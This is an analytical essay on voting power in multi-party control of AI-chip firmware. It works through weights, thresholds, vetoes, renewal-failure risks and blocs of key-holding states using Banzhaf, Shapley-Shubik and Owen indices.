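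Economists have reached similar conclusions by other routes. An influential 2006 paper by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson examined how to set voting weights in a union of unlike countries. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) reviews research showing that square-root weights maximize citizens' total welfare if their opinions are independent, while weights proportional to population do so if everyone in a country agrees. Kurz, Maaser and Napel found the same pattern in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), where countries choose from a range of policies instead of voting yes or no. They suggest that square-root weights may suit competition policy, where countries differ little, and that proportional weights could suit fisheries, where countries differ more because some are islands and others have no coast.

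Chip rules look similar to fisheries rules in that most people in a country would share the same interest. A limit on training runs, for example, would affect a country that builds frontier models very differently from one that doesn't.

Defenders of the square-root rule have two replies. Życzkowski and Słomczyński say that nobody has a good rival model, because the correlations vary by issue and over time. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) likewise calls the assumptions fragile but offers "no superior alternative". Kurth adds that weights based on real voting patterns would let citizens change the weight of their future votes by how they vote now. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) tries to supply the missing model with methods for estimating how strongly voters influence each other, and it derives the best weights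 from the result. But such estimates need voting data, and no country has held votes on chip firmware.

These replies justify a neutral assumption, but Straffin's shared probability, drawn at random, is as neutral as coin tossing. If each country draws its own probability, the average margin is half the population, so the best weights are proportional to population.

Accepting the objection would make an agreement harder to reach. Proportional weights would give China 59.4% of the votes among these five holders, so it could pass updates alone at any threshold up to that level and veto them at any threshold above 40.6%. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* cites research finding that, when the citizens within each country all agree, every country should have the same weight if the aim is to treat individuals equally well rather than to maximise their total welfare.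 China would then have 20% of the votes. Its square-root weight of 39% is about halfway between 20% and 59%, so negotiators could defend it as a compromise between equal states and equal citizens without claiming that citizens vote like independent coin tosses.

### Do governments follow their citizens?

Penrose's argument also holds only if each government votes as most of its citizens want. Życzkowski and Słomczyński admit that this is an idealisation, but argue that the theory sets a standard for a fair rule and doesn't try to describe how ministers behave.

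That defence is reasonable for a union of democracies, where voters can replace a government that ignores them, but it is much weaker for chip keys. China has no competitive national elections, so an ordinary citizen's chance of deciding its position is close to zero. The citizen's influence is that chance multiplied by China's power, so no number of extra votes would raise it much, and only the government would gain from them. As a single holder, the European Union adds a third stage, because citizens choose national governments, which must then agree on how the Union signs. A citizen's influence would also depend on the rule for reaching that agreement.

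### Should votes follow people or chips?

Population has little to do with who makes or owns AI chips. In the example, China has twice the votes of the United States, although American companies design most of the leading chips. Even Taiwan, with 23 million people, would have a weight of only about 5% if it joined as a sixth holder. A state that can stop others from getting chips has little reason to trade that control for a minority of the votes.

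Votes could be based on population because a rule about dangerous AI affects people whether or not they own chips. Population is also steadier than chip ownership and harder to misreport. I find this convincing on fairness, but it gives the chip-producing states no incentive to sign. An agreement could add a second test based on chips, although Penrose warned in 1952 that combining a population vote with a vote of one per country would favour large countries. A chip test would also favour some countries, probably the United States most.

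### Starting from the power and working back to the weights

Instead of starting from a formula, negotiators could agree on how much power each holder should have and then look for weights and a threshold that produce it. Voting theorists call this the inverse problem. It often has no exact solution, because a small group has only a limited number of different rules to choose from.

With two holders, either one has all the power or each has half. With three, Kurz (2012), in *On the inverse power index problem*, lists four possible sets of Banzhaf shares, apart from changes in who gets which share:

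- 100%, 0%, 0%
- 60%, 20%, 20%
- 50%, 50%, 0%
- 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3%

Suppose the United States and China wanted to split power 75% to 25% and leave the other key holders with none. With three holders, the closest possible split is 60%, 20% and 20%, which differs from the target by a total of 40 points. Adding holders barely helps, since Kurz calculated that the total difference is still almost 38 points with sixteen.

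*On minimum sum representations for weighted voting games* (Kurz, 2011) counts 1,111 different weighted rules for six holders. Lists of weights with the same winning coalitions count as one rule, as do rules that differ only in which holder has which role. There are 117 rules for five holders, 29,373 for seven and nearly a billion for nine. There are fewer power distributions than rules, because two rules can give the same distribution, as the thresholds of 67 and 34 do in the six-holder example.

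Kurz and Napel tested how closely these rules can match a target. For six voters, they tried 189,509 possible targets with whole-percentage shares. Even the best rule missed half of these targets by a total of 6.7 percentage points or more. For fifteen voters, the best rule came within about 0.1 points for half of a random sample of targets.

They compare three ways to search for the best rule:

- Hill-climbing starts with trial weights, calculates the resulting power and keeps making small changes that bring it closer to the target. It is fast, but it can stop at a rule that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere.
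- Enumeration generates every rule and picks the closest. It always finds the best one but becomes impractical beyond nine voters.
- Integer linear programming gives each coalition a variable that is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. A program then checks whether any consistent set of values comes within a chosen distance of the target. If one does, the program tries a smaller distance, and if none does, a larger one.

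Enumeration is the natural choice for chip keys because the groups are small. Kurz needed about one second to generate all the rules for seven voters. In the five-holder example, the closest of the 117 rules differ from the square-root weights by a total of about 9.6 points. One of these gives China 5 votes, the European Union 4, the United States 3, Japan 2 and South Korea 1, and requires 8 of the 15 votes. China then has 38.5% of the power, the European Union and the United States 23.1% each, and Japan and South Korea 7.7% each. No holder has a veto. These weights are easier to remember than square roots, and they produce a distribution of power closer to Penrose's target than the formula's threshold of 75.5% does.

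The formula does better in the six-holder example, where the largest weight is only 30%. It gives a threshold of 73.2%, at which the Banzhaf shares differ from the weights by a total of 10.5 points, compared with 14.7 points at a threshold of 67%. However, the higher threshold also gives the United States a veto.

Rules with more than one test offer extra choices. Kurz and Napel put the number of possible rules for six voters at 16,351 when rules aren't limited to a single weighted vote. The extra choices don't always help. For the six founding members of the European Economic Community, a single weighted vote came as close to the square-root target as any other rule, missing it by 5.2 points. For six key holders, a computer could list every rule with its vetoes, decisiveness and distribution of power, and negotiators could choose from that list before anyone proposed a number of votes.

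## Which states are pivotal at each candidate threshold, and who can stop a renewal?

Voting weights are hard to change because they usually reflect money or population, but a body can easily change its threshold, as Zick, Skopalik and Elkind point out in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota*. Holders of chip keys would set at least two thresholds, one for new rules and one for renewals.

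### Six thresholds, one set of weights

The table uses the weights from the six-holder example and varies only the threshold. The thresholds represent a simple majority, two thirds, three quarters, the IMF's 85%, near-unanimity and unanimity. Each count of pivotal cases is out of 32.

| Threshold | Measure | United States | China | European Union | Japan | South Korea | Joint seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
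| **51** (30 of 64 coalitions win) | Times pivotal | 18 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| | Banzhaf share | 33.3% | 25.9% | 22.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| | Shapley-Shubik | 35.0% | 26.7% | 21.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| **67** (17 win) | Times pivotal | 15 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| | Banzhaf share | 32.6% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| | Shapley-Shubik | 33.3% | 23.3% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
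| **75** (11 win) | Times pivotal | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| | Banzhaf share | 32.4% | 26.5% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| | Shapley-Shubik | 41.7% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| **85** (5 win) | Times pivotal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| | Banzhaf share | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| | Shapley-Shubik | 28.3% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| **95** (2 win) | Times pivotal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
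| | Banzhaf share | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| | Shapley-Shubik | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| **100** (1 wins) | Times pivotal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Banzhaf share | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| | Shapley-Shubik | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

At a threshold of 51 votes, the United States and China can pass an update by themselves with 55. The United States and the European Union have 50, so they need a signature from any one of the other four. Japan has no more power than South Korea because its 4 extra votes never change whether a coalition wins.

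At 67, Japan catches up with the European Union. The United States and China now need 12 more votes, and Japan has exactly 12.

At a threshold of 75, Japan's power falls back to South Korea's level, because the United States, China and Japan together no longer have enough votes. The only minimal winning coalitions are the three with exactly 75 votes, and the United States is in all of them. The joint seat is pivotal only when China refuses and everyone else signs.

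At a threshold of 85 votes, the United States, China and the European Union must all sign, and together they hold 75. Japan can supply the missing 10 alone. South Korea and the joint seat can supply them only together, so each is pivotal in only one coalition.

At a threshold of 95, the five largest holders must all sign, and the joint seat's signature never affects the outcome. At 100, all six holders must sign, so they have equal power regardless of their weights. When *n* holders must all agree, each has a Banzhaf share of 1/*n* and an absolute index of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which are 1/6 and 1/32 for six holders.

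### Small changes in the threshold

The fifty whole-number thresholds from 51 to 100 produce only twenty different rules. For example, the same eight coalitions win at any threshold from 76 to 80, so a negotiator who concedes four points within that range gives up nothing. Raising the threshold from 80 to 81 makes two of the eight lose and gives the European Union a veto.

It also leaves the joint seat powerless. At 81 to 83, the three largest holders must all sign, and they need 6 to 8 more votes. Either Japan or South Korea can supply these alone, but the joint seat has only 5. At 84, South Korea's 8 votes are no longer enough on their own, so the joint seat can be pivotal again. It loses all its power again at 93 to 95, so delegates for the smaller states could not assume that a stricter rule would help them.

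Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, call the relationship between threshold and power "highly erratic" when the weights are fixed. Here, the United States' Banzhaf share rises from 33.3% at a threshold of 51 to 35.2% at 54, then drops to 29.6% at 56. Boratyn and colleagues found much smoother patterns when they averaged over many random sets of weights. The largest voter's average share falls steadily as the threshold rises, while the second largest voter's climbs to a single peak and then declines. These averages help someone who must choose a threshold before the weights are known, but once the weights are settled, the only safe method is to calculate each state's power at each candidate threshold.

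Voters' power can also jump suddenly as the threshold changes when their weights are nearly equal. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (Oren, Filmus and colleagues, 2014) studies random weights that are likely to be almost the same. At most thresholds all voters have equal Shapley-Shubik values, but when the threshold is close to a multiple of the average weight, the strongest voter can have about twice the power of the weakest.

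The gap can be even wider with six key holders. Suppose four of them have 17 votes each and two have 16. At a threshold of 66, any four can pass an update, so all six have equal power. At 67, a group of four fails if it includes both 16-vote holders. Each 17-vote holder then has a Shapley-Shubik index of 21.7%, compared with 6.7% for each 16-vote holder.

### The order in which vetoes appear

A holder with *w* of the 100 votes has a veto at any threshold above 100 − *w*. As the threshold rises, vetoes therefore arrive in order of weight:

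| Holder | Lowest threshold with a veto | Times pivotal there | Shapley-Shubik index there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 71 | 12 | 43.3% |
| China | 76 | 8 | 35.0% |
| European Union | 81 | 6 | 30.0% |
| Japan | 89 | 3 | 23.3% |
| South Korea | 93 | 2 | 20.0% |
| Joint seat | 96 | 1 | 16.7% |

The last column gives the highest Shapley-Shubik index that each holder can have at any threshold. Zick and colleagues proved that a voter's index is always highest when the threshold equals the voter's own weight and, by symmetry, when it is one more than the combined weight of the other voters. The voter's veto begins at that second threshold.

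This explains why, of the six thresholds in the main table, 75 gives the United States its largest Shapley-Shubik share, 41.7%. At 75, the United States has a veto and China doesn't yet. The US Banzhaf share doesn't peak there and is slightly lower than at 51.

Raising the threshold from 70 to 71 leaves the United States' absolute Banzhaf index at 12/32, because it loses one pivotal case and gains another. At 70, the United States is pivotal when it joins the European Union, Japan and South Korea, because its 30 votes bring their 40 up to the threshold. At 71, that coalition is one vote short, but the United States becomes pivotal when all five others have signed, because their 70 votes are no longer enough.

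As with the permanent members of the Security Council, the Shapley-Shubik index gives far more weight to the case where everyone else has signed (1/6) than to the case where the United States is no longer pivotal (1/60). The United States' index therefore rises from 17/60 (28%) to 26/60 (43%). Its Banzhaf share also rises, from 28.6% to 33.3%, but only because the other holders are pivotal less often.

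The jump matters mainly if the other five often agree. If each decides by coin toss, all five sign in only 1 case out of 32.

At a threshold of 76, China can also block an agreement among all the other states, and the United States' index falls to 35%, the same as China's. Each new veto divides the advantage of holding one among more states. At unanimity, whoever signs last is pivotal, and all six states have an index of one sixth.

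### A larger share of less power

The holders' total power shrinks as the threshold rises, which the main table's percentages don't show. The six holders are pivotal a combined 54 times at a threshold of 51, 46 times at 67, 20 times at 85, and 6 times at unanimity.

The United States' absolute Banzhaf index falls from 18/32 (56%) at a threshold of 51 to 5/32 (16%) at 85, while its share of all holders' Banzhaf power falls only from 33% to 25%. Far fewer coalitions can pass an update at the higher threshold, so there are fewer cases in which one more signature would complete a winning coalition. No other holder gains the power the United States loses.

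Moving from a threshold of 51 to unanimity raises the joint seat's Banzhaf share from 3.7% to 16.7%, even though the seat is pivotal in one coalition instead of two. Its power to prevent action rises from 7% to 100%, while its power to initiate action falls from 6% to 2%. A government that joined the bloc to keep harsh rules off its chips would therefore choose unanimity, but one that wanted new safety rules adopted would not.

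Boratyn and colleagues also give a formula that estimates decisiveness from the number of holders *n* and the threshold *q*, written as a fraction of the total:

Average decisiveness ≈ 1 − Φ(√(2(n + 1)) × (q − ½))

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *x*. The formula estimates the average over all possible sets of weights, so it needn't fit any particular one, but it comes close here:

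| Threshold | Formula, six holders | Six-holder example |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49% | 47% |
| 67 | 26% | 27% |
| 75 | 17% | 17% |
| 85 | 10% | 8% |
| 95 | 5% | 3% |

Before they agree on how many votes each holder gets, negotiators could therefore estimate how hard it will be to pass updates, but not how much power any one holder will have.

### What a refusal does when the firmware expires

Unlike the rules of an ordinary council, the rules on a chip with expiring firmware lapse unless enough holders renew them.

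The designs rely on permissions that expire because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a message telling it to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that letting a chip's permission run out is the only reliable way to switch it off remotely. Petrie calls his version a deadman's switch and likewise argues that no "off" signal can be relied on to reach a shielded chip in an unknown location with no internet connection.

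Proposals differ on what happens when a licence expires. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the device locks down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or keep running at reduced capacity. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an expired chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, which is hardly different from a shutdown for training a large model.

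Because of expiry, a holder with a veto over renewals can shut down chips by refusing to renew, even those of states that have obeyed all the rules.

Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that concentrates the authority to disable chips, and mentions proposals to spread it, such as requiring several independent jurisdictions to agree to a shutdown. Nobody has designed these in detail. Under expiry, holders must instead agree to keep the chips running, and the chips stop if they fail to agree.

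A separate threshold for renewals can restore some of the balance. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring *k* of *n* parties to approve "the update (or lack of update)", so that no single actor can impose excessive restrictions. If a threshold of 67 applied to everything, 34 votes could shut down the chips. A renewal threshold of 51 raises the number of votes needed to 50.

The next table compares several renewal thresholds. The last column assumes that each holder signs 99% of renewals, independently of the others, and that firmware lasts three months, so there are twenty renewals in five years.

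| Votes needed to renew | Refused votes that stop it | Who can stop it alone | Chance of at least one failure in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 67 | Nobody | Below 0.01% |
| 51 | 50 | Nobody | 0.4% |
| 67 | 34 | Nobody | 1.4% |
| 75 | 26 | United States | 19% |
| 85 | 16 | United States, China, European Union | 46% |
| 95 | 6 | All except the joint seat | 63% |
| 100 | 1 | All six | 70% |

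The risk of a failed renewal jumps between the thresholds of 67 and 75, where the United States gains the first veto. Without a veto, a renewal fails only if at least two holders refuse at the same time, but once the United States has one, its missed signature alone can stop a renewal.

Assuming that governments refuse independently favors the low thresholds, since a crisis could lead several to refuse together. Refusals would also last, because a parliament that blocks one signature will probably block the next, as the US Congress did for years with the IMF reforms. Even so, it would be reckless to apply a threshold of 75 or more to renewals if expired chips lock down completely.

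Lost keys create a similar risk. Petrie lists the deletion of authorisation keys as a possible attack, because chips would stop permanently if nobody could issue licences. If one holder can veto renewals, destroying that holder's key is enough to stop them. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places.

### Who can stop a renewal at 51

With a threshold of 51, no holder can block a renewal alone. The United States comes closest with 30 votes, but the other five have 70. The following groups have at least 50 votes and would fall below 50 if any member left:

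| Group | Votes refused | Votes left for renewal |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | 55 | 45 |
| United States, European Union | 50 | 50 |
| United States, Japan, South Korea | 50 | 50 |
| China, European Union, Japan | 57 | 43 |
| China, European Union, South Korea | 53 | 47 |
| China, European Union, joint seat | 50 | 50 |
| China, Japan, South Korea, joint seat | 50 | 50 |

Every other blocking group contains one of these seven. Four of the seven have exactly 50 votes. If the treaty required "at least half" of the votes (50) instead of "more than half" (51), these four could not stop a renewal, because the remaining holders would have just enough votes to pass it.

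China and the European Union together have 45 votes, which is too few to stop a renewal, but the support of any other holder would give them enough. The joint seat's 5 votes are therefore as useful to them as the United States' 30. This gives the smaller states a stronger bargaining position than one might expect from their 3.7% Banzhaf share at a threshold of 51, but only if China and the European Union both want to block.

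*Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) notes that Coleman's distinction between preventing and initiating matters only when the threshold is above one half. At 51, the difference is small. The United States could have stopped 60% of successful renewals and rescued 53% of failed ones. For rule changes at 67, the figures are 88% and 32%.

If rule changes need 67 votes and renewals need 51, thirteen groups can block a rule change but not a renewal, including China with Japan (37 votes) and the United States with Japan (42 votes). Like a blocking minority in an ordinary council, these groups can only prevent rule changes. A group with 50 votes or more can block both, so it can threaten to shut down the chips unless the rules are changed.

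Carrying out the threat would also hurt the group that makes it, since its own chips would stop too. The threat is most believable from holders that depend least on AI chips or, as Aarne and Petrie fear, from one that has secretly learned to bypass the mechanism. Voting-power indices don't measure these differences. They give South Korea and Japan the same power over a renewal at a threshold of 51, even if one would lose far more from a shutdown.

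### How low can the renewal threshold go?

A lower threshold protects better against shutdowns but makes it easier to keep an outdated version running after most holders have replaced it. If holders with at least 67 votes have signed a stricter version, the others have at most 33. To renew the old version at a threshold of 51, they would need at least 18 votes from holders that also signed the new one.

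If the United States, China and Japan signed the stricter version, either the United States or China could secretly help the other three holders renew the old one. Japan could not, because it and those three would have only 45 votes together. At a renewal threshold of 34, any one of the three signers could provide enough votes. At 33, the other three could renew the old version without anyone signing both, and could openly ignore the new rule indefinitely. For new rules to bind the holders that oppose them, the two thresholds must add up to more than 100.

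With very few approvers, no renewal threshold works well. Aarne and Petrie consider three major states or blocs, each with one vote. If one signature is enough for a renewal, any of the three can keep an old version in use. If a renewal needs a majority, two must sign, so any two can refuse together and make demands of the third. If all three must sign, any one can refuse and make demands of the other two.

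They add that some people might welcome this leverage, because a group that could block renewals could press the others to share the benefits of AI more equally or to accept stricter safety rules. This goes further than their argument that AI development should continue only with every major party's consent, because it lets some parties extract concessions from the others rather than only protect themselves.

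*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the power to withhold renewals as the main appeal of this kind of licensing. It calls such licensing a controllable pause button, because governments or an international body could halt AI development even after the chips were in use. In the six-holder example, any group with half the votes could block renewal at a threshold of 51. At 75, the United States could block it alone. A high threshold suits someone who thinks an unnecessary pause would do much less harm than failing to pause when necessary.

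Every blocking group has this leverage, whatever its purpose. With the same 50 votes, a group could force a reckless developer to accept a safety rule or a careful one to hand over its technology. Aarne and Petrie's case for accepting this leverage therefore depends on who the likely blockers are and what they want, which the voting rule can't determine.

### Sanctions that expire

The European Union already has a rule of this kind. Its economic sanctions on Russia used to lapse every six months unless all member states agreed to extend them. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) says this meant governments critical of the sanctions could use the renewals for blackmail. In June 2026, after a change of government in Hungary, EU leaders extended the sanctions for a year for the first time, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders agree to extend sanctions on Russia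 for one year* (2026).

The EU also keeps sanctions listings that expire separately. On 14 September 2026, envoys failed to agree to renew them for six months. According to The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026), they extended the listings by a week, to 22 September, to allow more time. Euronews' *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026) attributed the deadlock to France and Slovakia.

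Both responses could work for chips. If firmware lasted a year instead of three months, five years would require five renewals instead of twenty, and the chance of a failure at a threshold of 75 would fall from 19% to 5%. However, an owner could keep using an outdated version for up to a year. A very short extension could have a lower threshold than a full renewal, since running an old version for another week does less damage than running it for another three months.

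Holders could also vote well before the expiry date. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing voluntary commitments between states early, so that everyone has some warning if one party intends to pull out. Such warning would matter even more for chips, because a firmware lapse hurts every chip owner, whereas a sanctions lapse hurts the governments that wanted the sanctions.

Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question for systems in which several parties must approve large training runs, and notes that no prototype exists. Automatic signing might help with renewals. A government could set its signing device to approve each renewal unless told otherwise, so the chips would keep running if its parliament stalled. The government would then have to act deliberately to refuse a renewal, though it could still threaten to refuse.

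Aarne and Petrie consider a more drastic solution, which is to make updates optional and let owners keep their current version. No one could then shut down the chips by refusing to sign. But owners would install only updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen over time but never tighten. This would suit an agreement that began with very strict rules, perhaps after a serious accident, and added exceptions as evidence of safety accumulated.

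### A permissive baseline

The force of a threat to block a renewal depends on what expired chips can still do. If they revert to a baseline ruleset, their owners keep whatever uses it allows. Petrie and colleagues compare this ruleset to a bill of rights because it protects some forms of computing from whoever holds the keys.

They suggest letting clusters too small to do anything highly dangerous run freely, and letting larger ones run specific workloads that authorities had signed as safe, such as a particular model with its safeguards in place. If the authorities approved most popular models this way, chips that serve ordinary users might run on the baseline all the time, and only developers would need a current licence. A blocked renewal would then stop frontier research but leave hospitals and businesses with the models they already used.

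Aarne and Petrie think a baseline that allowed most uses apart from AI research and development could make a separate renewal vote unnecessary, since expiry would no longer be catastrophic. But in the six-holder example, dropping that vote would let a group with 34 votes halt frontier research by blocking every update at the 67-vote threshold. With a separate renewal vote at a threshold of 51, a group would need 50 votes to do so. Major developers would probably still insist on the renewal vote.

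A permissive baseline also reduces what a holder loses by refusing. A holder that only uses approved models would lose almost nothing if the firmware expired, while a holder whose companies train new ones would lose a great deal. Blocking would do less harm to the world as a whole but might happen more often, and holders without frontier developers would gain leverage over those with them.

The choice of baseline would also be hard to reverse. Because no one could reliably make owners update it, any loophole would remain for the life of the chip, and approval of a model that later proved dangerous could not be withdrawn. A narrow baseline is safest in this respect, and it leaves the power to block renewals largely intact.

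## What changes when states sign as a bloc or always oppose each other?

In the counts so far, each of the six holders decides by itself. But allies may agree to sign together, and rivals may always oppose each other. Either behavior changes who is pivotal, even if every weight and threshold stays the same.

### A bloc with 62 votes

Suppose the United States, the European Union and Japan always sign or refuse together. They then act as one holder with 62 votes, facing China with 25, South Korea with 8 and the joint seat with 5. With only four holders, each can be pivotal in at most 8 cases. The table gives the number of cases, with the Banzhaf share in brackets:

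| Threshold | Bloc | China | South Korea | Joint seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 8 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 67 | 7 (70%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 75 | 5 (50%) | 3 (30%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 85 | 4 (50%) | 4 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

At a threshold of 51, the bloc decides alone. At 67, it needs 5 more votes, which any of the other three can supply. China then has no more power than the joint seat, although it has five times as many votes. China's absolute Banzhaf index falls from 34.4% without the bloc to 12.5% with it. Aarne and Petrie expect fear of this kind of collusion to lead major states to insist on a veto.

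At a threshold of 75, the bloc needs 13 more votes, which it can get from China or from South Korea and the joint seat together. At 85 it needs 23, and only China has that many, so the two smallest holders are powerless.

### Why a smaller share can mean more influence

The next table compares the bloc with its three members acting separately:

| Threshold | Members' separate shares, added up | Bloc's share | Bloc's absolute index |
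|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 63.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 67 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| 75 | 61.8% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 85 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If combined power share is the test, the three states should form a bloc at a threshold of 51 or 67 but not at 75 or 85. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis reasoned this way about the 15-member EU Council. Two other researchers had calculated that voting as a bloc would reduce the combined Banzhaf share of Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece from 32.2% to 24.7%. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why these governments would ever vote together if they lost power by doing so.

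Felsenthal and Machover reply in *Annexations and Alliances* (2000) that a share only compares a voter with the others. A bloc can make its members more influential and outsiders more influential still. This happens in the six-holder example at a threshold of 85. Without the bloc, the United States and China are each pivotal in 15.6% of cases. With it, the bloc and China are each pivotal in 50%, because China no longer needs three separate governments to agree before its signature matters.

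Adding up the members' absolute indices doesn't measure a bloc's power either. At a threshold of 51, the indices of the United States, the European Union and Japan add up to 106%, which can't be a probability. Several holders can be pivotal in the same coalition, so the sum counts some coalitions more than once.

Felsenthal and Machover compare each member's influence before and after joining a bloc. The bloc needs an internal rule to decide its vote, and a member can affect the result only by changing that vote. A member's influence is therefore its absolute Banzhaf index within the bloc multiplied by the bloc's absolute Banzhaf index in the overall vote. The same reasoning applies to Penrose's two-stage vote.

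If the three allies settle their position by simple majority, any two can commit all three, and each is pivotal inside the bloc half the time. They might instead require agreement from the United States and at least one other ally, which makes the United States pivotal three quarters of the time and each of the others one quarter.

| Threshold | Acting separately: US, EU, Japan | Any two decide: each member | US and one ally decide: US, others (each) |
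|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 56.3%, 37.5%, 12.5% | 50.0% | 75.0%, 25.0% |
| 67 | 46.9%, 21.9%, 21.9% | 43.8% | 65.6%, 21.9% |
| 75 | 34.4%, 21.9%, 9.4% | 31.3% | 46.9%, 15.6% |
| 85 | 15.6%, 15.6%, 9.4% | 25.0% | 37.5%, 12.5% |

At a signing threshold of 85, the United States, the European Union and Japan all gain influence under the simple majority rule, even though their combined share falls from 65% to 50%. At a threshold of 67, their combined share rises, but the United States loses influence under that rule. Requiring the support of the United States and one ally would prevent that loss without reducing the influence of the European Union or Japan.

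At 51 and 75, one of the three members loses under either rule. The three members could still make the bloc worthwhile by tossing a coin before each update to decide which rule to use. At 75, the United States would then have 39.1% and the other two 23.4% each, so all three would gain. At 51, the European Union would break even and the other two would gain.

The same method can be used to answer Garrett and Tsebelis. If any three of the four southern states could commit the bloc, each state would be pivotal in 13.3% of cases. When they voted separately, Italy was pivotal in 11.3% of cases, Spain in 9.3%, and Portugal and Greece in 5.9% each.

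Felsenthal and Machover also found the opposite problem in a bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The bloc would have an absolute index of 19.75%, slightly more than the sum of its members' separate indices, but under any single internal rule at least one member would lose power. Tossing a coin between two rules would solve this too.

### Middle powers and outsiders

Felsenthal and Machover proved that two holders can never both gain by forming a bloc. The bloc's absolute index is the sum of the two holders' separate indices, and no two-member voting rule gives both of them more than half of it. At a threshold of 67, the European Union and Japan would have 43.8% together, or 21.9% each, the same as each has without the bloc.

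If South Korea joined the European Union and Japan, however, the bloc would have 40 votes and an absolute index of 62.5%. If any two members could decide the bloc's vote, each member would have an index of 31.3%, up from 21.9% for the European Union and Japan and from 9.4% for South Korea. The alliance would weaken both of the largest holders, reducing the United States' index from 46.9% to 37.5% and China's by more, from 34.4% to 12.5%.

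A bloc's internal voting rule also affects the power of outsiders. Counting a bloc as one ordinary holder assumes that it signs half the time, which is true when any two of its three members can decide. If all three had to agree, the large bloc of 62 votes would sign only one update in eight. China's absolute index at a threshold of 67 would then fall from 12.5% to 3.1%, because China's signature can't change the outcome when the bloc refuses to sign.

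The European Union is already a bloc of 27 states. If it used the Lisbon rule to decide how to sign, Germany's influence on an update at a threshold of 67 would be about 20% × 21.9%, or 4.4%. If states voted by coin toss, the Union would sign only about 13% of the time, and the share of updates that pass would fall from 27% to about 18.5%.

### Dividing the bloc's power among its members

A bloc's internal rule works only if members obey it, and each member would still have its own key and could sign with outsiders. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a way to take such threats into account. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) describes it as two levels of bargaining. Blocs first negotiate with each other over their shares. The members of each bloc then divide its share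 according to what each could achieve with other blocs if some of its partners stayed out. Part of one bloc can deal with another bloc only if all of that other bloc takes part.

The Owen value extends the Shapley-Shubik index to this setting. Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and colleagues (2024), in *Necessary players and values*, give the formula, which for a holder *i* is:

Owen value = Σ 1 / (m × C(m−1, r)) × 1 / (p × C(p−1, t)) × [v(R ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ T)]

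*m* is the number of blocs, with a holder outside any alliance counting as a bloc of one, and *p* is the number of members in *i*'s bloc. *R* is a set of *r* other blocs that sign in full, and *T* is a set of *t* other members of *i*'s bloc. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The sum covers every possible *R* and *T*.

The result is the share of signing orders in which *i* is pivotal, counting only orders where the members of each bloc sign one after another. For the bloc of the United States, the European Union and Japan at a threshold of 67, there are four equally likely situations when its turn comes:

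| Who has already signed | Votes needed from the bloc | Who can supply them | US chance of being pivotal | EU and Japan, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67 | The bloc can't | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea, the joint seat or both, but not China | 54 to 62 | Only all three members | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| China, alone or with one of the other two | 34 to 42 | The US and either ally | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| All three outsiders | 29 | The US alone, or the other two together | 2/3 | 1/6 |

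The averages are 5/12 (41.7%) for the United States and 1/6 (16.7%) each for the European Union and Japan. They add up to 75%, the bloc's Shapley-Shubik index when it acts as a single holder. All three gain on this measure, since they had 33.3%, 15% and 15% when acting separately.

The Banzhaf-Owen value replaces the two fractions in front of the bracket with 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ and 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. It gives 46.9% for the United States and 21.9% for each of the other two bloc members. These are the same as their absolute Banzhaf indices without a bloc, because all the outsiders act alone and the formula therefore covers the same 32 combinations. The three values add up to 90.6%, more than the bloc's own absolute index of 87.5%.

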